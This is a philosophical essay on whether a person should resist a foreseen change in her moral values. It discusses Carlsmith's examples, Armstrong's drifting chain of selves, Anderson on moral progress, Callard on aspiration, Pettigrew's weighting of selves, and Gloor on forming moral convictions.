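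### The novel and the machine

Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns its readers into egoists can satisfy all four criteria. The novel contains no falsehoods, and it works because of its content, since a different story would not make people egoists. The altruist approves of reading books and isn't used to avoiding them. After reading it, he can explain that he had never appreciated how attractive living for oneself could be. Only the endorsement criterion can protect him, and only if he learns in advance what the book will do to him.

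Carlsmith's other case is a machine that induces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to regard that time as the highest good, because the machine rewards their brains so strongly. Someone who now cares more about other things than pleasure learns that the machine would change his mind too. The information criterion seems to favour going in, since he would find out what the experience is like. Afterwards he could say that he hadn't known what he was missing, but an addict could say the same. Before he enters, he may endorse trying things before judging them but not flooding his brain with reward.

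The content criterion counts against the machine, because a reward that strong would presumably make people value whatever came with it. But Carlsmith supposes that the reward is of the same kind as the pleasures of travel, good food and romantic love. Anyone who rejects the machine for this reason therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to what people learn by falling in love.

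The drug in variant (c) fails all the criteria: it gives Anna no information about cruelty, it could instil some other belief equally well, it is not a method she endorses, and whatever the later Anna says about her old mistake will be wrong about what changed her mind. A change that fails in all these ways is very unlikely to be learning, but a change that passes may still be brainwashing carried out through sophisticated argument.

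Denny and the altruist both change their minds because something has become vivid to them. Denny can picture the piano as vividly as the lives and would presumably still donate, but the novel makes only one side vivid. To test the altruist's change in the same way, we could imagine that he also read an equally gripping book about the people an egoist neglects, and that a friend read the two books in the reverse order. If each agreed with whichever book he had read last, neither would have learned much about how to live. If both ended up as egoists, the change would be harder to dismiss, although an altruist could reasonably ask for a further test.

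### Armstrong's chain

Anna faces a long series of changes, and a series can go wrong even if every change in it looks acceptable. Armstrong made this point in 2013 in *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to Death*, the post with the chain of selves. "CEV" is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The chain runs as follows:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself a perfect utilitarian towards humans, and more altruistic towards animals.
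3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition. He extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 has the same trouble with the boundary of life, because of things like viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
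6. Armstrong 6 can't say what makes a thing worthwhile, and makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that he should try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong imagines a series of selves in which each chooses the next, but the first, Armstrong 1, rejects the last, Armstrong 7. He doesn't think the final values gain any merit from having developed out of his own, because he thinks torture could make him accept any values. He claims only that such drift is possible, and he wants his initial values to prevail when they conflict greatly with the later ones.

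Several commenters found mistakes in the individual steps. Sentience may have no sharp boundary, but it doesn't follow that all living things are equally sentient. Deciding to value everything worthwhile is circular, because "worthwhile" means worth valuing. Another commenter noticed that the later steps mostly change who counts as "others" rather than increase concern for them. If we care about others because they feel pleasure and pain, that reason extends to the higher animals but stops well short of viruses and rocks.

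Armstrong told one critic to substitute a different drift if this example didn't work for him. That is a fair reply, but it concedes that the example may be flawed. Armstrong 1 presumably already knows that a vague boundary can still be a boundary, so he could have objected to the fourth self's reasoning by his own standards, without looking at where it led. A chain without such a mistake would be more worrying.

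It is easy to construct one with numbers. Represent a person's values by a direction, and suppose that each self accepts a successor whose direction is within 15 degrees of its own. If each of the first six selves turns 10 degrees the same way, then, writing vₙ for the direction of the nth self,

|vₙ₊₁ − vₙ| = 10 ≤ 15 at every step, but |v₇ − v₁| = 60 > 15.

Each self accepts the next, but the last is four times the acceptable distance from the first. The last self can also end up out of range when the turns don't all go the same way. If each self were equally likely to turn left or right, six turns could form 64 equally likely chains. Only the 20 chains with three turns in each direction would finish within 15 degrees of the start, so random turns would put the last self out of range in 44 of the 64 cases.

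One commenter imagined showing Armstrong's chain to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks for the first forbidden transition and a general rule that prohibits it. The person isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer, and the AI then asks for the rule that determines which upgrades are safe. Someone replied that the first step must be the forbidden one, since getting a few steps right without knowing what one was doing would be a remarkable coincidence. Someone else blamed the last step because it was plainly wrong, while the others at least had reasons behind them. Neither answer works in the numerical version, because the six turns are all the same size and the mistake lies in their total.

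### Consent, veto or cap

Three rules could govern such a chain. Under *consent at each step*, a change may go ahead if the current self accepts it, so the 60-degree chain is allowed. Under a *veto*, the first self may reject the endpoint. In the example, he would permit the first turn of 10 degrees but forbid the second, which would put his successor 20 degrees away from him. A *cap* limits the number of steps in advance, so a cap of three would stop the chain at 30 degrees.

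A commenter suggested the cap of two or three steps so that values could change but not end up anywhere horrifying. But the cap doesn't limit the size of each step, and three turns of 15 degrees would make 45. The commenter would also let the improved self raise the limit. The self at 30 degrees could then authorise three more turns and arrive at 60, so the change would again depend on consent, only given at longer intervals. To prevent this, the first self would have to deny his successors the power to revise the limit, much as Parfit's Russian did with his estates.

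The same commenter considered a veto that would stop an AI from ever giving a person values she now finds objectionable. He thought this safe in one sense, but pointed out that profoundly racist people would then never accept a non-racist version of their own values, even if more evidence and fewer biases had produced it. Another commenter compared Armstrong to children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and who look for a safe solution to the problem of growing up.

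The commenter who would not give the first self a vote until he had gone through all the arguments also found Armstrong's chain ridiculous, but he objected to the reasoning at each step, not to the conclusion. He added that every theory of population ethics he had met had highly counterintuitive implications. If so, a person who rejected every view with counterintuitive implications would have no view left on the subject.

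One commenter proposed a debate between the first self and the last, with the last self's values accepted only if the first self was convinced. Asked whether hypnosis and clever manipulation would count as convincing, the commenter excluded anything that either self would regard as unfair manipulation if it had all the facts. A critic replied that this must mean all the *morally relevant* facts, and that finding out which facts those are was a large part of the original problem. The commenter also conceded that the debate might not persuade a racist, and thought people would just have to accept that.

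The debate is still better than a veto without a hearing, because a racist who hears the case might change his mind. Anna's recoil seems best suited to a delaying power of this kind. She may halt the process when she sees where it is going, inspect it, and let it continue if she finds the arguments good. In variant (b) the delay would end once she had heard and accepted the argument. In variants (c) and (d) it would be permanent. In (d) this is because she couldn't follow the arguments, so the rule would shut her off from any moral truth too difficult for her present self. How much this drawback matters depends on whether there are such truths.

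### The defender of slavery

A Jamaican planter in 1750 would have recoiled if Omega had shown him what most people now think about slavery, and he would have been wrong. People often cite cases like this to argue that recoil deserves no weight.

The planter's case proves that a sincere recoil can be mistaken, but not that recoil from future moral views is usually mistaken. The proof assumes that slavery is wrong. We have every reason to accept this, but in using it we judge the planter by our own standards. Because we hold the views he recoils from, we are bound to count his recoil as an error. People in a society whose morals had changed at random would be equally bound to count their predecessors' recoil as an error. A fair count would include people who would have recoiled from views that later generations adopted and then dropped, such as the enthusiasm of many educated people in the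 early twentieth century for sterilising the "unfit". An abolitionist of 1830 would also have been right to recoil if she had learned that a later century would bring slavery back.

During the nineteenth century, the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus, and most people today regard the change as moral learning. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how we can know this without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. Her answer, which she also gives in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to evaluate the process that produced the change. If a society changed its norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to believe the change was progress. She names two such processes, reducing bias and "experiments in living", in which people try out a moral principle in practice.

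The planter could follow some of this reasoning. If he quarrelled with a neighbour about a boundary, he would insist that the judge have no money at stake and that the court hear both sides. Discussion of slavery among planters broke both rules, since they profited from slavery and enslaved people had no say. He could admit that a discussion that included enslaved people would be better run before deciding what it should conclude.

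He might reply that enslaved people, like sheep, are not a party to the dispute. Anderson's test is not wholly neutral here, because someone has to decide whose voice counts. But the reply would be awkward for him, because his colony put enslaved people on trial for crimes and so treated them as responsible for their actions, which it did not do with sheep.

Private argument seems to have done less for abolition than philosophers might hope. Anderson (2015) argues that traditional moral arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome biases that racism and inequality had entrenched in America. According to the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she found that answering the moral question of slavery took many years and a variety of people, and involved action as well as talk. *The Quest for Free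 Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines experiments with free labour in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after emancipation. By contesting the terms, freed people helped to shape what others understood freedom to be. Anderson argues that systematic moral biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help to construct and interpret such experiments.

Anna planned to spend her years reading, arguing and reflecting, and she should ask Omega who else took part. If the later Anna came to approve of cruelty after long conversations with people who had suffered it, the forecast deserves some attention. If those people stopped taking part as the years went by, her reflection begins to look like the planters' discussion. She could find out who took part without first settling whether cruelty is wrong. But some of the weak can't take part. An infant, for example, has no views to contribute,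 even though an experiment in permitting cruelty would be an experiment on him.

The history also gives some reason to doubt reflection. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown says that people questioned slavery in many civilisations and that slaves periodically attacked it, but that no enduring or successful moral campaign arose until the British abolitionist movement of the 1700s. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent movements. A moral discovery can be true even if it was made only once and might never have been made. But this history suggests that sincere reflection can go on for centuries without finding a moral truth, which lowers the reliability, or probability of getting things right, that Anna should assign to her own reflection. The slaves' attacks complicate this inference, since the people best placed to object did so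 repeatedly. Some may have objected only to their own enslavement, but few people with power asked for their views.

### Whether recoil is an input

When people reason carefully about morality in private, they usually aim at *reflective equilibrium*. The judgements they fit together include general principles as well as verdicts on particular cases, and either kind may have to give way. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks that:

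- he may not let a child drown to save an expensive suit;
- he may buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child;
- there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

These can't all be true. Carlsmith imagines that Giovanni would give up the last of them. Someone else might give up the judgement about the suit instead. Either could end with a consistent set of judgements, and the later Anna may be in equilibrium too, so reaching equilibrium doesn't guarantee that one has learned anything.

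Anna's recoil could enter the process in several forms, but not all of them should count as new inputs. Disgust by itself is not a judgement, so it can't be consistent or inconsistent with her other judgements. Her judgement that cruelty is wrong was already among her inputs before she met Omega, so she shouldn't count it again. But she now also judges that there must be something wrong with a programme of reflection that would end in approval of cruelty, and this new judgement belongs among the inputs. Carlsmith allows people the same kind of doubt about a favourite procedure that would lead them to give up a cherished value.

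Anna's judgement about the programme is then one of many she has to weigh, and she may end up rejecting it. If she finds that the programme was careful, included the victims and gave her reasons she can assess, she will have to trust it more or explain why she doesn't. She would be cheating if she kept this judgement fixed and adjusted only the others.

The method would admit the planter's recoil on the same terms, which may seem too generous. John Rawls, who gave the method its name, proposed to begin only with *considered* judgements, leaving out those that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The planter's recoil fails this test because his income gives him a stake in the answer. Anna's may fail at first because she has just had a shock, but she can wait a few weeks and see whether she still thinks the same. She should also apply the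 test to the later Anna, who may have become rich or powerful since and may gain from concluding that cruelty is permissible.

### Values one only partly grasps

Anna might lack the standards she would need to appreciate the later view. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term *aspiration* for setting out to acquire a value that one can't yet properly appreciate. In "The Problem of Self-Creation", a chapter of her book *Aspiration* (2018), she takes up a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from her old values, she has only worked out the implications of who she already was. If it doesn't, the change was not her own doing.

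Callard has experienced both ordinary self-improvement and aspiration. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) describes how she gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, who always cooked her meals with meat. She already valued being a good guest, so she changed her diet. When she began graduate work in classics, by contrast, she could have said only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She struggled through thousands of pages of translation to find out what was good about translating.

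Callard answers the dilemma by arguing that people can have an inkling of a value before they grasp it. A student who wants to love classical music pinches herself to stay awake at a concert. Nobody who loved the music would need to, so the pinch makes sense only as a step towards hearing it as a music lover does. Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*. Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that someone who acts on such reasons knows that her conception of the good she is pursuing is not quite right. The full justification for what she does comes only at the end.

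A promise or a vow would give the earlier self authority over the later one, and Callard's account reverses this. The earlier self is "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority", and she measures herself by the person she is trying to become. If Anna set out to become morally wiser, the later Anna may be that person. A student who finds a late Beethoven quartet ugly shouldn't conclude that her teachers are wrong to admire it, and Anna's recoil may be a similar beginner's reaction.

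Callard does not think that every change of values is aspiration. She denies that anyone can aspire to be a gangster, because there is no value for him to come to appreciate. *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of the book, explains that "we cannot learn what is not there". On this view, Anna's change would count as aspiration only if the later Anna had found something of value, and Anna wants to know whether she would have. In the essay on education, Callard acknowledges that she is assuming the changes she discusses are for the better. Her theory explains how someone *could* learn a new value, but it can't show whether Anna would be doing so.

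Thomason suspects that Callard has moralised the goods a person can aspire to. She cites Motörhead, whose singer said they would be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, and thinks it worth trying to say what was good about that ambition. If she is right, people can aspire to more things than Callard allows, and the fact that someone aspired to a value is even weaker evidence that the value is morally sound.

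It can also be hard to tell aspiration from its imitations while it is happening. In another of Thomason's examples, a person who is trying to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Callard follows Joseph Raz in holding that a change is a person's own work if she responds to what she *takes* to be reasons. In variant (c), the later Anna credits her years of reflection, so she might sincerely believe that she had responded to reasons when the drug had caused the change. Teachers and friends don't remove the difficulty. In an interview in *Philosophy Not Working for You?* (Miller's Book Review), Callard says that aspirants need help from others, but that friends can also lead a person away from aspiration towards corruption.

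*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, argues that Callard's aspirants have no actual desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. That may be unfair to the music student, who has presumably enjoyed some of the music already. Her early enjoyment matters for Anna's case because it gives the student something to go on before her aspiration is complete. Anna has seen nothing good in permitting cruelty, but she has glimpsed the value of other things, such as fairness and a better understanding of what other people suffer, and she planned to reflect for their sake.

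If Anna began to find some merit in the later view as she read, for instance that some of what she had called cruelty was a hard kind of care, she would have a reason to read further. She would still have no reason to try the view out on anyone. A student who pinches herself to stay awake through a season of concerts and never comes to like the music has lost some evenings, but if Anna acted on her inkling about cruelty and it turned out to be mistaken, she would have hurt other people.

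## Choosing now for a self with other values

Anna still has to decide what to do tomorrow morning. She doesn't know whether the later view is correct or whether the reflection that leads to it is sound, and finding out could take years. Meanwhile she can carry on, change course or stop, and her choice will affect what sort of person she is when she next has to choose.

### The argument for resisting

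A short argument suggests that she should prevent the change.

1. Anna acts on the values she has now.
2. A later self with different values will serve those values less well than a later self who shares them.
3. So Anna has a reason to prevent the change.

The argument doesn't assume that the later view is false, and it looks persuasive in the case of cruelty. Anna wants the weak to be safe in ten years, whether or not she still cares about them then. Most people's concerns extend beyond themselves in this way. Hardly anyone would accept $1,000 today in exchange for having their family tortured a minute after their own death.

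As a general rule, however, the argument proves too much. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, recalls telling his brother that he might learn to like broccoli. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because premise 2 is false of broccoli. The brother wants to avoid a nasty taste, and a later self who enjoys broccoli will avoid nasty tastes just as well. Anna's concern is different, because cruelty would hurt its victims just as much if she stopped minding it.

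People can also want to have other values. In a fuller draft of the same book, Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would have this effect. If he became more frivolous, he would serve his present love of seriousness less well, yet it would be odd to tell him that he must therefore avoid Gail.

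People care about how they come to have their values, as well as which values they have. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preferences about how one's preferences change *preference-change preferences*. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that alter people's tastes by recommending things to them, but the idea applies more widely. Someone might be glad to become more generous but still object to being made so by subliminal messages.

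Anna began reflecting to find her moral mistakes, so besides wanting the weak to be safe from cruelty, she wants to treat others as she really ought to, whatever that turns out to require. In variant (a) these wishes don't conflict, since the creatures feel nothing. In variant (c) both give her reason to refuse the drug, because it would teach her nothing. They conflict only if an argument, or a route she can't follow, leads her to permit real suffering.

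Preventing every change would therefore be a mistake by her own present values. Suppose she holds fifty moral opinions, five of them wrong, and ten years of reflection would correct four of those errors but spoil one of the sound opinions. If she froze her opinions today, she would keep five errors, whereas if she reflected, she would end up with two. If the spoiled opinion mattered more than the four corrected ones put together, as one about cruelty might, she would have reason to take special care of that opinion, but not to freeze all fifty.

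### Value drift between generations

*Value drift* is a change in a person's or society's values that they would not have endorsed beforehand. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel have both been relaxed about values changing across generations. Goertzel expects human values to keep evolving, as they always have, now alongside AI and other technology. Hanson thinks it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'.

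Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the theory of rational agents, calls this attitude *value deathism*. He compares it to the way people come to terms with dying. Because they believe death is almost impossible to avoid and find this hard to bear, they persuade themselves that it is good or isn't really the end. But something unavoidable can still be bad. Nesov thinks that if our descendants' values differ from ours, the future will be much worse by our standards than it could have been, and that we should admit the loss even if we can't prevent it. He adds that gradual change is no better than sudden change if it leads to the same values, though it is easier to regard as normal.

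He is right that inevitability doesn't make a loss acceptable. Anna would be reasoning badly if she accepted cruelty merely because Omega is never wrong. But one can agree with this and still accept Hanson's conclusion. If Hanson thinks the change is less than ideal, he may already count it as a loss but believe that preventing it would do more harm.

It is also doubtful that every change in values is a loss. Many of our ancestors condemned lending money at interest. If they could have seen how ordinary loans help people buy houses, some would probably have changed their minds without going wrong by their own standards. A person may even want future decisions to be made by people who have seen what the future is like. Nesov's claim avoids this objection if it concerns only drift, which is by definition change that the earlier values don't endorse. But then he can't infer that the future will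 be worse by our standards from a change in values alone. He would need to know how much of the change will be drift.

Anna's case also differs from that of a whole generation because our descendants will be other people. They have some claim to live by their own values, and fixing those values in advance might wrong them. Anna can change her reading plans without wronging anyone in that way. In both cases, though, third parties may be harmed, such as children whom a crueller generation mistreats, and they have a claim against whoever would hurt them.

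### Reasons that lie in the future

Premise 1 also needs care. Anna can act only on the values she has now, but she may be wrong to ignore reasons she will have later. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argued that if a person will have a reason to do something, she already has a reason to prepare for it. Someone who will need Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it today, even if she feels no desire to. Nagel thought this follows from seeing oneself as a person who persists through time, for whom the present is only one time among others.

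Pettigrew's example of Fernando is harder than the example of learning Italian, because a person can learn Italian without giving up anything she believes in. Fernando's pension scheme lets him make a binding decision to commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He would like to do it, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children, which puts him in much the same position as Parfit's Russian. If he will then have a good reason to favour his children, Nagel's principle implies that he has a reason now not to commit the money.

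But Nagel's principle concerns the reasons a person will have, which may differ from the reasons she will *think* she has. Nagel considered someone who expects to adopt principles that she now finds pernicious, and he was not convinced that prudence requires her to serve them. Omega has told Anna only what she will later regard as a reason, so she cannot apply the principle until she knows whether she will be right.

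In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit allowed that a person may give no weight to future desires if they rest on ideals she now thinks worthless. This seems right, if incomplete, and it distinguishes Anna's case from Fernando's. Anna finds nothing of value in the ideal her later self will hold, so she may give no weight to the desires that rest on it. Fernando thinks helping one's children is less important than helping the very poor, but not worthless, so he should give his later preference some weight.

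An eighteenth-century man who recoils from rights for women sees no value in that ideal. When someone discounts a future ideal because she thinks it worthless, her decision is only as good as her opinion of the ideal. If she has reason to expect that better knowledge will lead her to adopt it, she should be less sure of that opinion.

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams wrote that "the correct perspective on one's life is from now". He rejected the idea of a person surveying all the times of her life impartially. He argued that people's projects give them a reason to go on living in the first place, and that they can't set these aside and treat life as a rectangle to be filled with as much satisfaction as possible.

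Anna has to deliberate from now, but this doesn't tell her what to care about. She may care now about what she will need when she is old, or about finding out where she is wrong. A better test for Williams is a woman of twenty-five who feels no concern for her old age and saves nothing. Nagel can say that she is overlooking a reason to save. Williams would have to find something she already cares about that saving would serve, and there may be nothing. Nagel seems to have the better account of pensions, where the later self's needs are real and undisputed. Anna's later self wants her to accept a moral opinion, not to provide for a need, and Anna can refuse without neglecting her own future.

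### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew looks for a rule that gives appropriate weight to both present and future values. He works with *expected utility theory*, in which a person assigns each possible outcome a *utility*, a number for how much she values it, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The theory has no rule for which utilities to use if her values will change.

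One solution is to deny that a person's values really change. Pettigrew likes lemon sorbet best at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream by Friday. If someone asks him on Monday what to deliver on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. Throughout the week he values the pleasure of eating, and only the flavour that provides it changes. He agrees with this analysis of the ice cream case, and notes that Nagel proposed something similar for a related problem.

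Pettigrew doesn't think it works for Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She values conformity only slightly more than deciding things for herself, so the conservation job would suit her better now. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity far more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. If her constant value is getting whatever she endorses at the time, she should join the police, however far her values would have to move for that slight gain. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to choose to change one's values, and asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to give it up on such terms. Anna might ask the same if someone told her that she would be a little more content as a defender of cruelty.

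The solution also puts too much emphasis on satisfaction at each moment. In Pettigrew's example, Chinara wants to have written a novel. She will want this the whole time she is writing, but she knows that writers stop caring about it once they finish. So she would never have what she wants while she wants it, yet it seems perfectly reasonable for her to write the book.

Pettigrew's own proposal is to combine the utilities of a person's different selves. In a later summary, Pettigrew describes himself as "a corporate entity", a collection of selves with different values who together make up one person. Each self's utilities receive a weight, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose the scores for Anna are these:

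| | By her present values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Anna stays the same | 10 | 6 |
| Anna changes | 2 | 9 |

If w is the weight of her present values and 1 − w the weight of her later ones, staying the same wins when

10w + 6(1 − w) > 2w + 9(1 − w),

which simplifies to 11w > 3. She should stay the same if her present values have a weight of more than 3/11, or about 0.27. With equal weights, staying scores 8 and changing scores 5.5. Her present values can prevail even with a minority of the weight because they have more at stake, a difference of 8 points against 3.

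This assumes that a point means the same for both selves. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature, which one can measure equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of one self's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves her choices on her own exactly as they were. But if we multiply the later Anna's scores by k, the threshold becomes

w > 3k / (8 + 3k).

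With k = 2 it is about 0.43, and with k = 10 about 0.79. (Adding a constant to her scores makes no difference, because it raises both options equally.) So before Anna can use the rule, she needs a rate for converting one self's scores into the other's.

One candidate, which Pettigrew calls the *zero-one rule*, assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to her best. If staying and changing were the only options, the threshold would be one half. The rule is simple, but it would give the present Anna's horror the same weight as the later Anna's preference, which might be mild.

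The 6 in the table is also puzzling. If Anna stays the same, she will never have the later values, so nobody will exist who would give staying a 6. It's not clear why she should consider the opinion of someone she can decline to become. If she counts only the selves who would exist, staying gets 10 now and 10 later, while changing can't average more than 9, so staying scores higher whatever the weights. For Aneri, the same method could still favour the police if her present values had a small enough weight, because her later self would be slightly better suited than she is now.

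Someone then has to set the weights. Pettigrew, drawing on Parfit's idea that people are more closely connected to some of their future selves than to others, suggests that people may reasonably give more weight to selves whose values are closer to their present ones. That seems sensible for career choices, but if Anna sets the weights this way, a self who approves of cruelty will receive almost no weight, and her present values will have decided the matter. The later Anna could use the same principle to give almost no weight to the present one. To agree on weights, they would first have to agree on how much say each should have in setting them.

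Even good weights would settle only what is best for Anna across all her selves. The weak are not among those selves, so their suffering affects the total only to the extent that one of her selves minds it.

### Refining values and replacing them

Some philosophers see a decision like Anna's as a reason to think further before calculating anything. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information can't lower a rational person's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem about thinking over one's own values.

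In the opening example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first each sees only two options, to fight or to divide it. After talking, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange suits them both. They have *refined* an option by distinguishing different ways of carrying it out.

Suppose Anna is wondering whether to be strict with the child in her care, and gives this option a value of 5. She suspects that she is lumping together two kinds of strictness, one that keeps him safe and one that teaches him obedience. She thinks that on reflection she will value one at 8 and the other at 2, but she can't yet tell which. If she acts now without distinguishing them, she can expect a value of 5, whereas if she thinks first, she can pick the one worth 8.

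In general, let A be the option she currently ranks highest and U₀(A) the value she gives it. Refinement will divide it into two options with values u₁ and u₂, and she will think it q likely that doing A would have meant doing the first. The theorem has two main conditions:

- **Reflection:** U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂], where E stands for her present expectation. She doesn't expect further thought to make A look better or worse on average.
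- **Uncertainty:** she thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

The larger of two different numbers is always greater than any average that gives some weight to both. So, as long as q is neither 0 nor 1,

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂] = U₀(A).

Anna can therefore expect to do better by refining first. This version assumes that thinking involves no loss. London and Mohseni also consider a version in which each refinement involves a fixed loss and the gains shrink towards zero. A person should then keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. If successive refinements would bring gains of 3, 1 and 0.3, and each involved a loss of 0.5, Anna should do two and stop.

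The theorem gives Anna a good reason not to treat her first thoughts as final. But Omega's forecast violates the reflection condition, because Anna now puts a very low value on being cruel and expects to put a higher value on it after her years of thought. She could satisfy the condition by raising her valuation today, but that would mean deferring to her later self, and the theorem doesn't show that she should.

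Some changes satisfy both conditions without the person learning anything. Suppose a pill has an even chance of making Anna value protective strictness at 8 and the obedience kind at 2, or the reverse. Her average valuation of each stays at 5, and the two values are certain to differ, so by this calculation the pill is worth 3 points, as much as thinking was. But by her present values it is worth nothing, because it would only make her favour one kind of strictness at random.

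So the theorem supports reflection only if Anna learns more about what she already cares about from the values she ends up with. London and Mohseni say they are modelling how a person specifies more precisely the commitments she already endorses, which they distinguish from experiences that transform her preferences. In variant (b), the theorem may apply if the argument makes explicit something Anna was already committed to. It doesn't apply in variant (c), where one set of values replaces another, and in variant (d) she couldn't tell whether it applied.

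### When to form convictions

Nobody can refine every value before acting, and some opinions have to guide the refining. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor contrasts two strategies of reflection. People who reflect *conservatively* have formed convictions, meaning opinions they guard against unwanted change. People who reflect in an *open-minded* way try to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and put off forming convictions. Most people fall between the extremes, and can be conservative about one question and open-minded about another.

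Gloor denies that either open-mindedness or conservatism is always the better strategy. An open-minded person must eventually become more conservative to reach any conclusion. From the start, she must also decide whom to talk to, what to read first, and whether to trust a version of herself whose mind she has altered. Most people have had far more practice judging cruelty than planning ten years of reflection, so if she is competent to make those decisions, it is not obvious why she would be incompetent to decide that cruelty is wrong.

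Long reflection also has dangers. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it would trade away their other values for more, and would feel that they had discovered a moral truth about sweets. He also worries about reflecting in comfortable seclusion, with the world's problems on hold. Many people devote themselves to a cause because they see that others urgently need help, and they might never develop that commitment in seclusion.

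A commenter on the post asked how anyone could form a moral conviction safely, since he might later hear a persuasive argument against it. The only protection he could think of was to avoid hearing or considering such arguments, and that could damage his whole system of beliefs. Gloor answered that convictions needn't be so rigid. A person with a conviction thinks she is very unlikely to change her mind, and cares about not doing so for reasons she wouldn't endorse. Gloor wouldn't mind much if his friends pressured him into liking beetroot, but he would mind if they changed his moral convictions that way. He would still be open to changing them through a process he endorsed.

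Gloor lists good and bad reasons for forming moral convictions early and for staying open-minded. One bad reason for forming them early is that, without objective moral truths, people can't be wrong about their values. A better reason is that a person doesn't trust herself to resist unwanted influences during reflection, and the view is too important to put at risk. He also thinks it reasonable for people to form a conviction if they can't help it and understand the alternatives well. He suggests they test that understanding by seeing whether they could state an opponent's position well enough to pass for a supporter. A person has good reason to stay open-minded if she is still unsure after really trying to form an opinion, or suspects that her overall picture of the question is incomplete.

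By these standards Anna has a fair case for being conservative about cruelty. She holds her view firmly, it matters a great deal, and Omega has given her specific grounds to distrust how her reflection would change it. But she can't yet state the later Anna's position, let alone pass for a supporter of it, so she should still want to hear the argument. The eighteenth-century man might also say that his view of women is too important to put at risk, but he would do badly on Gloor's test if he had never listened to anyone who disagreed with him.

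Gloor also discusses people who keep reflecting because moral realism might be true. He thinks someone without convictions loses little by this, since any view she adopted now would feel arbitrary. Someone with a conviction would give up something real. She became committed to her view because of particular things, such as what cruelty does to people, and these would matter to her just as much even if some careful thinkers would never agree with her. So the bare possibility of realism gives Anna no special reason to drop her view of cruelty and start again. How far she should defer because of that possibility depends on how likely she thinks realism is.

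### Reversible steps

Anna seems to face a choice between continuing, which is good for learning but dangerous for the weak, and stopping, which is safer but leaves her mistakes in place. London and Mohseni show that refining the options can sometimes remove such a conflict by revealing an option that does better on both counts. Anna could continue in at least two ways. She could act on each conclusion as she reaches it, or she could follow the argument wherever it goes but refrain from cruelty in the meantime. If she refrains, she learns almost as much and puts the weak at much less risk.

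She should also prefer reversible steps. She wrongs nobody by holding back needlessly, and she can stop holding back at any time, but she could never undo what she had done to her victims.

The same reasoning applies to the changes in Anna's mind, but it is harder to tell which of those are reversible. She can't unread a book. The later Anna will be able to go back to her old reading and her old friends, but she will see no reason to, and a step is reversible in practice only if the person who has taken it might still want to reverse it. Anna could therefore take the steps slowly and write down beforehand what would make her suspicious. She could also ask a friend who isn't following the programme to tell her if she starts explaining away things that used to trouble her. The friend may be wrong, but he won't have gone through the same changes.

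Caution of this kind sometimes favours change. Anna refrains from hurting anyone while she waits, but women go without rights while the eighteenth-century man waits to be sure they should have them, and nobody can give them those years back. If he is seriously unsure, he should support their rights now and continue the argument afterwards.
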